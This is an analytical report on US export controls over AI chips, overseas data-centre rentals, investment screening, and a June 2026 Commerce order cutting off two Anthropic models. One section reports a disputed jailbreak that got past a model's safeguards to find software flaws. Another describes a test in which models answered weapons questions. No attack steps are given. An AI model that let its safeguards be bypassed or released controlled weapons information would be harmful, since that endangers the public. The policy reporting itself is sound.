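All these tests applied to shipped chips. When an engineer in Beijing trains a model on a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to its export rules (law firm Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia's fastest chips without Nvidia having to design a weaker version for it.

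Giant data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh points out that most of this was legal, under a system the US government had chosen.

The rule of 19 November 2026, which also deleted the entry for model weights, ended the general permission. An exporter now needs a licence to send 3A090 chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The parent company's headquarters count too, so the rule still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore.

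Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the limit in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The same allowance, 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, would cover about 330 B200s or 5,070 H20s. If the chips ran all year at 40 per cent of full speed, a plausible rate for training, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One data centre could therefore, without a licence, rent Chinese companies enough computing each year to train a model just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

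An operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as connected sites that in effect run as one, pooling their computing, sharing the work and keeping copies of the same data. If an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s at each of two sites, each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. But if the sites are linked, their combined capacity is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

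If the two sites really are separate, neither needs one. Separation would seriously hamper training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would matter much less for inference, since a company can run a copy of its finished model at each site and send users to whichever is free. The definition is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

Under the rule, BIS restricts remote access by attaching a condition to the chips themselves. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, although news reports said it does. If a data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the limit years after it bought its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule greatly narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it.

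This left a gap inside the United States, because chips that an American company sells to a data centre in Texas are never exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

BIS also left out commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it saw no comparable threat in them. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers run.

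BIS also began to require licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

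### How long each gap stayed open

| Way around the controls | In use or known by | Closed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened July 2025 | 17 months |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 months |

The October 2023 date for the A800 and H800 comes from another letter. BIS had given exporters until 17 November to comply, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to comply immediately. Nvidia took about a month to respond to the first test with the A800, and even less to respond to the second with plans for the H20, while the government took between seven and seventeen months to respond to each chip.

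All but the last of these lags are short compared with the 45 months for which the computer threshold stayed unchanged in the 1990s. BIS had noticed the renting by October 2023, when its rule cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked cloud companies to comment on possible controls. It then spent three years, under two presidents, deciding what to do. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said that companies might see a draft as early as September 2026. Existing data centres have a further 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, which extends the lag for them to 40 months.

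### What the controls achieved

Chip designers can build to an exact threshold, and critics of 3A090 could cite the H20, 1.3 per cent below the line, as proof that such a list only leads to chips designed around it. But BIS could hardly have kept the numbers secret, because exporters have to know what they may ship. Under a vaguer standard, such as "useful for training advanced AI", every exporter would have had to guess.

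Defenders of the controls can argue that each of Nvidia's redesigns gave customers less performance, and that the loss grew each time. The A800 lost a third of the original chip's connection speed, and the H800 lost more than half. The H20's rated processing speed was 85 per cent lower than the H100's, so a customer needed almost seven H20s to match one H100. This argument is convincing on chip design. The 2023 test did what BIS wanted for training, and its main fault was that it ignored memory.

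Chinese chipmakers could not easily fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate US controls on chipmaking equipment caused much of this shortfall, so it is only indirect evidence of 3A090's effect. The shortfall helps explain why Chinese companies tried so hard to get Nvidia's chips.

Smuggling seems to have weakened the controls more than redesigned chips did. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, this would be around a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. If the estimate is roughly right, smugglers brought in several times what Huawei could make in 2025.

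The public evidence for it comes from trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China goes by where goods were made and Taiwan by where it first shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in these figures at about $11 billion or more in 2026. But the total of 1.5 gigawatts also rests on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't fully check the total.

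The chips in this trade were already well above the control threshold, so no redrafting of the threshold would have stopped the trade. The same was true of the chips that Chinese companies rented legally in Malaysia. By 2026, who was using the chips and where mattered more than the exact numbers in 3A090, which is why BIS left the test unchanged that November and based its new limit on customers.

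In response to the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of those deals may go ahead once the operators have licences. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and keep running their finished models on rented chips abroad.

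## The search for "emerging technologies" and the screening of foreign investment

In 2018, Congress told the government to find technologies that would matter to national security before they appeared on any control list. This was harder than writing the first chip thresholds in 2022, when BIS could refer to Nvidia's existing products. Congress also tied this search to the screening of foreign investment, so that a new entry on the export control list could require an investor to notify the government before buying into an American company.

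By late 2026 BIS counted 47 technologies it had listed in this way. Only one was a type of AI software, and its entry had expired in January 2023.

### Two laws in one bill

Both laws were part of a defence bill that the President signed on 13 August 2018. One was the Export Control Reform Act, which also gives BIS its general power over the Commerce Control List. The other was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). It widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

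The link between them came from a bargain in Congress. An early version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review American companies' joint ventures abroad, which can hand know-how to a foreign partner. Members dropped this in return for a duty on the Commerce Department to find and control sensitive technologies itself, according to Representative Michael McCaul, whose account appears in Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*. (The government later wrote separate rules for American investment abroad.)

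Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, as published by FindLaw, requires the President to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already on older control lists. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. They must also give the public notice and take comments.

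Commerce must then require a licence for whatever the process identifies, at least for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The State Department must propose the same control to the groups of allied governments that keep common export lists. If a group has not agreed after three years, the agency may decide whether the US should keep the control on its own.

This route is slower than BIS's usual one because it requires BIS to take comments, a step from which Congress exempted ordinary export controls. However, Section 1758 allows interim controls, including by "is informed" letter. The government has used letters for AI models as well as chips. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a letter in June 2026 telling it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

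FIRRMA counts anything BIS controls under Section 1758 as a "critical technology". This is a dynamic reference, so the law's scope changes whenever BIS adds or removes a Section 1758 control. The full definition, in eCFR's *Critical technologies*, also covers weapons, nuclear equipment, certain germs and toxins, and items that BIS controls under agreements with other governments or for regional stability.

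BIS cites regional stability as its reason for controlling the AI chips in 3A090, so those chips are critical technologies independently of Section 1758. BIS gave the same reason for its entry on model weights. When it deleted that entry in November 2026, this part of the investment law no longer covered the weights either.

### From a listing to a mandatory filing

Suppose a company in Denver sells software that trains a neural network to find vehicles in satellite images. In 2021 a Swedish mapping company wants to buy 5 per cent of it, with a seat on the board. The two companies would have had to work through these steps:

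1. BIS had listed this kind of software in January 2020, with regional stability as the reason. The software was therefore a critical technology.
2. A company that develops a critical technology is a "TID U.S. business". The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data.
3. A 5 per cent stake would not give the Swedish company control, but a board seat was enough to make it a "covered investment". Under the rule in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology would have had the same effect. There is no minimum size.
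4. An exporter needed a licence to send the software to Sweden, as to every country except Canada.
5. The companies therefore had to send CFIUS a declaration at least 30 days before completing the deal.

The fourth step makes the result depend on who is investing. A Canadian buyer would not have had to file, nor would the Swedish buyer if BIS had required a licence only for China. The buyer's large shareholders also matter. In one example in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, exports to the buyer's country need no licence, but the parties must file because 25 per cent of the buyer is owned by a person from a country for which a licence is required.

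The parties must file only if the technology counts as critical on the day they sign a binding agreement, or at an earlier step such as a public offer. If the government lists the company's product the next day, they don't have to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. Delays in updating the export list therefore also delay the filing requirement for investments.

The export list used to have less influence. In a pilot programme that began in late 2018, the Treasury required filings only for companies in 27 listed industries, and the programme covered 114 transactions before it ended in February 2020. In September 2020 the Treasury replaced the industry test with the licence test, as Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings* describes. It did not update the whole regulation. As of August 2026, in the regulation's first worked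 example, a company still did not have to file because its product was not specifically for a listed industry.

### Fourteen categories

BIS began its public search on 19 November 2018 with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a notice that named 14 categories of technology, including biotechnology and hypersonics. The AI category had 11 subfields, including neural networks, computer vision, "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". Some were very broad. "Natural language processing" would cover every chatbot, and "planning (e.g., scheduling, game playing)" would cover a chess program.

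BIS used the notice to ask the public for help identifying specific technologies within these categories, and did not yet control any of them. Its first question was how to define "emerging technology". It gave people 30 days to reply. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) that BIS had once allowed 60 days for comments on spraying and fogging systems. BIS later extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 and received 246 responses.

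In August 2020 BIS published a second notice, about "foundational" technologies. This one suggested no candidates. It drew 54 comments, and BIS never published a list of foundational technologies.

In June 2021 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a staff report on the delay. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021) concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Critics of BIS generally quoted this as the commission's own finding, although the report carried a disclaimer that the commissioners might not share its views. One of the report's examples was an advisory committee that Commerce had asked to identify technologies five to ten years ahead. The committee received this mandate in June 2018 but did not meet under it until May 2020. In November 2021 ten Republican senators wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about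 the law, according to Torres Trade Law.

In May 2022, BIS used a proposed rule on marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), to announce that it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and would call them all "Section 1758 technologies". It admitted that the sorting had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". The toxins were hard to sort. They occur in nature, so they are hardly emerging, but chemists had recently found easier ways to make and purify them. Nothing changed for CFIUS, because FIRRMA counts both kinds as critical technologies. McCaul objected that foundational technologies would now escape control.

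### What BIS listed

BIS publishes a table of its Section 1758 controls on its *Emerging Technology Division* page. The table lists the geospatial software, which only the United States controlled, and 46 technologies that it controls jointly with other governments. Fifteen of these came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on controls for arms and dual-use goods. The other 31 came through the Australia Group, which does the same for chemical and biological weapons.

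| Published | Number | Main items | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | Microwave transistors, post-quantum encryption, underwater microphones | Wassenaar |
| June 2020 | 25 | 24 chemicals used to make chemical weapons, single-use cultivation chambers | Australia |
| October 2020 | 6 | Chipmaking software and know-how, tools for breaking into locked devices, sub-orbital craft | Wassenaar |
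| October 2021 | 1 | Software for machines that make DNA | Australia |
| August 2022 | 4 | Chip design software, two semiconductor materials, engine technology | Wassenaar |
| January 2023 | 4 | Marine toxins | Australia |
| December 2024 | 1 | Machines that make peptides | Australia |

None of the 46 is an AI system. Three are indirectly connected to AI because they help companies make advanced chips of any kind. These are software for the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, know-how for polishing silicon wafers (both October 2020), and software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer and more compact type (August 2022).

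The total of 46 also overstates what the search produced. More than half of the items are chemicals that BIS added to a single entry on one day, and counting them as one item would reduce the total to 23. Rafaelof noted that the June 2020 items seemed to come from talks already under way with other governments, rather than from any of the 14 categories. Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* adds that BIS might have been able to impose some of the controls without Section 1758.

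BIS did eventually impose important controls in the AI subfields from its 2018 notice, but it used its general power instead of Section 1758. It listed AI chips in October 2022, almost four years after naming "AI chipsets" in the notice, and model weights in January 2025, more than six years after the notice. It left both entries out of its Section 1758 table.

### The geospatial software

The one AI entry had the number 0D521. BIS created it on 6 January 2020 in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a kind of network suited to images) on pictures of the ground. The software had to do all four of these things:

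- let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface;
- adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network to detect the object;
- use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A definition this narrow is easy to avoid. A program that met every other criterion but took typed commands instead of mouse clicks would have fallen outside it. The wording was also unclear in places. In *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), Akin Gump asked whether "geospatial" covered only images from satellites and aircraft, or also laser scans from self-driving cars and panoramas taken on phones. The entry could have missed close substitutes for the software that worried BIS and still caught products with no military use.

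Akin Gump's lawyers also stressed that this was not a Section 1758 control. The published rule supports this, since it never mentions Section 1758. BIS had instead used a temporary series of entries that it set up in 2012. The lawyers suspected that BIS wanted the control to start at once, and Section 1758 would have required it to propose the rule first. BIS later put the software in its Section 1758 table anyway. Whether the control fell under Section 1758 made no difference for CFIUS, because the regional stability control was enough to make the software a critical technology.

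Entries in the temporary series last one year unless BIS renews them, and the government has to seek the agreement of its allies in the meantime. BIS renewed 0D521 in January 2021 and January 2022. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and whose members included Russia, but the members did not agree to it. After three years BIS could have kept the control on national security grounds, but it let the entry expire in January 2023, just over a month after ChatGPT's public release.

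### Why it took so long

BIS's own explanation was that the terms were undefined. The Act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational" and does not say how to tell them apart, so BIS spent three and a half years on a distinction that, as it later pointed out, the law did not require. But this can't have been the main obstacle. Morrison Foerster expected that dropping the distinction might lead to more listings, but listings slowed. BIS listed 37 of the 46 technologies before May 2022 and nine in the four and a half years since, only one of them after January 2023.

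Waiting for allies seems to have mattered more. Section 1758 allows the United States to impose a control first and seek agreement afterwards, but BIS did this for only one of the 47 technologies in its table, the geospatial software. It proposed a US control on the marine toxins in May 2022 and made it final eight months later, in *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), after the allies had accepted it. Controlling the peptide machines took 27 months from the first notice in September 2022, with a proposed rule in April 2023.

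One good reason to wait is that when a foreign company sells an equivalent product, an American control sends customers to that company and does little for security. Akin Gump described this effect in 2018 and said technologies with foreign equivalents were generally poor candidates for a control that only the United States imposed.

Officials also worried about damaging the industry they wanted to protect. In the 2018 notice, BIS said it sought controls that would "avoid negatively impacting U.S. leadership" in science and technology. One danger was that export rules also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled source code to a foreign employee counts as an export. Akin Gump noted that, under the geospatial entry, an engineer on a work visa could need a licence to receive code they had written themselves. A similar control on all neural networks would have affected much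 of the staff at any American AI laboratory.

Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that this caution was correct because many controls on AI software would not work and would therefore fail the three tests in Section 1758. Cremean says agencies declined to impose substantial controls for this reason. The argument is fairly persuasive for published algorithms, which anyone can download. It is weaker for unpublished model weights, which a developer can keep on its own servers and which BIS did list in 2025.

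Congress also made delay easy by setting no deadline in Section 1758 for Commerce to identify technologies. The section requires reports to CFIUS and to Congress at least every 180 days, but Commerce could meet that requirement by describing a search that had found very little. CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows no amendment to the section up to April 2026, so Congress did not add a deadline or a definition even after the criticism of 2021.

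### What CFIUS could still review

Rafaelof argued that without the list, CFIUS struggled to find risky deals. American AI start-ups received just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and clear definitions would probably have forced some of the investors to file. The total does not measure how much of that investment CFIUS missed. If BIS had listed AI technologies and required licences only for China, a Japanese or German investor would not have had to file.

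Several trade lawyers thought the harm was small. "I don't really buy it that much," Scott Flicker of Paul Hastings said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS's ECRA Delay Not Significantly Hampering CFIUS Efforts, Lawyers Say*. CFIUS can review a deal that nobody has notified, and by 2021 its staff were checking press releases and company websites and telephoning firms in Silicon Valley to find such deals. In May 2020, for example, CFIUS stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors. Robotics was one of the 14 categories, but BIS had not listed any robotics technology under Section 1758.

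This answer works for takeovers, because CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, whatever the business makes. It works poorly for smaller stakes. Flicker himself acknowledged that CFIUS might see more of some minority investments in AI and biotechnology if those technologies were on the list. The list can also determine whether CFIUS has power over such investments at all, because it can review a stake without control only if the company is a TID business.

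If the Swedish mapping company had waited until February 2023 to sign, the Denver company's software would no longer have been a critical technology. The buyer could have taken its 5 per cent stake, its board seat and access to unpublished technical plans without filing. CFIUS could not have reviewed the deal even if it had learned of it, unless the Denver company was a TID business for another reason, such as holding sensitive personal data or making listed encryption products.

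Many AI companies will have such a reason, so the gap left by the missing list is smaller than it looks. But without a mandatory filing, which gives CFIUS 30 days' warning, it may learn of an investment only after the deal has closed and the investor has seen the technical information.

As of December 2026, the rules therefore draw an odd line between AI companies. A company that designs chips above the 3A090 thresholds develops a critical technology, and a Chinese investor who wants a seat on its board has to file first. Buying those chips and training a frontier model on them does not by itself make a company a developer of critical technology.

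## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government has tried to control exports of AI models in two ways. The first was ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, which BIS never enforced. The second was a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by name. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

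### The entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, after about a year of study with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

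That threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The entry may therefore have covered no models when it appeared.

A developer needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. The main exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries move closed weights to any country not under an arms embargo, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. These companies had to store the weights in facilities that met set security standards. BIS also claimed control over weights that foreign companies produced abroad using the chips listed in 3A090, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's database entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

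The entry did not cover open weights, which anyone may download. A developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company, but it could post the same weights online for anyone, including the Chinese army, without one. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic. That seems too harsh, because the American companies with the strongest models kept their weights closed for commercial reasons. The entry would therefore have applied to the models BIS was most worried about, once they were large enough.

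The entry also covered only the weights, and a person using a chatbot never receives a copy of them. In its guidelines for approved data centres abroad, BIS wrote that giving customers access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, was "not prohibited". Even if BIS had enforced the entry, ordinary users of a hosted model would not have noticed a difference.

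Companies were due to start complying with the framework on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. In one version of its press release, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it said it had "initiated" one. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which has a special procedure for voting such rules down. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it meant to use its discretion. It also confirmed to GAO that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

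BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS deleted 4E091 in a rule on 19 November, 22 months after creating it. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule kept the parts of the framework BIS found useful, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made AI chips.

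### From Mythos Preview to the letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and agencies, so they could fix their own software before attackers had anything similar. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

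The government's response came mostly in June:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The President signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
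| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

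### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick had not asked Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the export rules treat as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people could use the models. An email address does not show a user's citizenship, and blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let in a French student in Boston. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice. Because a mistake could lead to criminal charges, the only safe course was to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

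The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that such a ban would bar most engineers at American AI companies from using their own companies' best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents. The order could still have denied access to some of the researchers Anthropic needed to address the government's concerns.

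Commerce corrected this on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in its annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although Anthropic considered its safeguards stronger than Mythos 5's, because Anthropic had built it for the general public and Commerce had approved only a short list of users.

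The episode lasted 18 days. Foreign governments lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see that release as a response to the order. The marketing may have been one, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order.

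### A disputed jailbreak

Lutnick's stated reason was the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He was apparently responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

In the administration's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

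Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that someone had asked Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic also said that it had spent weeks, and thousands of hours in total, testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. The company argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled.

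On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said that judging such risks was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce (S&P Global, 2026).

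The outcome does not show whether Commerce or Anthropic was right. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", and that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic might have repaired a serious weakness, or Commerce might have found a face-saving way to drop its objection to a minor one. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order covered too little as well as too much. It took Fable away from hospitals and banks that were using it to find flaws in their own systems, while a foreign spy could do the same work with a rival's product.

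Some observers suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had named the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still fighting over that designation in court. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the order. A letter to one company invites this suspicion because nobody can compare the company's treatment with a general rule.

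### What Commerce relied on

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, as the government had done for Nvidia's chips in 2022 and 2025. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often shortly before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the use of a letter as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

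One of the two provisions cited in the letter was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence services. It is a catch-all control, which means that the licence requirement depends on who will use an item and for what, whether or not the item is on a list. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of the countries in two other groups. BIS may inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item under the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that such a service will get it.

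A catch-all is useful because it has almost no update lag. Officials can wait until a product worries them and then name it, without having to foresee the technology and describe it in an entry. The letter arrived three days after Fable 5 became public, while BIS had taken more than six years to get from its first public notice about AI to an entry for model weights. But a letter covers only the products named in it. Lutnick named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a successor would have needed another letter.

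The harder question is whether a rule about spies from a few countries can justify cutting off ordinary users elsewhere, such as a dentist in Portugal. Commerce could answer that spies could easily use someone else's account. AI chips have reached China through third countries, and passwords are easier to share than servers are to ship. This is a fair reason to check customers everywhere, but a poor one for requiring a licence for every foreigner, which would make the words "specific exports" and the list of countries nearly pointless. Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for the order's worldwide reach.

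Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of Section 1758 that allows interim controls by letter. That provision supports Commerce's position, but the four House members asked whether Commerce had first followed the section's process for identifying a technology, which includes interagency review and public notice. Kessler told the committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. That may be true of letters issued under the catch-all, but it doesn't explain how Fable came to be an emerging technology under Section 1758. BIS never added Fable to its table of Section 1758 technologies.

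The point could have mattered to investors, because FIRRMA's definition of critical technology includes technologies controlled under Section 1758. If Lutnick's reliance on the section was valid, Anthropic may have become a developer of critical technology on 12 June and stopped being one on 30 June, at least for these models. A foreign investor who signed an agreement in the first four days could not have learned this from any public document.

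BIS stopped enforcing 4E091 in May 2025 but did not rescind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mistakenly suggests that Commerce could not use the entry because it had been rescinded. To use it, Commerce would have had to revive part of a rule it had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and the entry would have restricted the model's weights, not its users.

### Is remote use an export?

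If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, the model runs on one of Anthropic's servers and sends back a page of text. Commerce can require a licence only if Anthropic has exported something, or if it has "released" technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might say Anthropic had exported: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

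The weights fit the export rules best because they are technical information that lets anyone with enough chips run the model. But the lawyer in Toronto never receives the weights, so controlling them would affect only the few foreign employees who handle them.

A model's answers to users abroad cross the border, and they can count as "technology", which the export rules define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a program wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions about weapons to models from four American developers, without trying to jailbreak them. Every model produced information in at least one category of weapon that would probably need a licence under the separate rules for military exports. The experiment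 shows that the models will answer such questions, but the testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

On this view, a developer is already an exporter whenever its model gives a foreigner controlled information, even if the user tricked the model into it. This is probably the government's best argument, but it would justify only a much narrower order, because most answers, such as a summary of a contract, have nothing to do with a controlled item. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no controlled item that they helped to make or use.

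That leaves access, which Commerce tried to control. *Harvard Law Review* explains why this is difficult. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable user sees no weights, source code or design. When the letter went out, BIS still had its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions that remote computing was not an export on its website.

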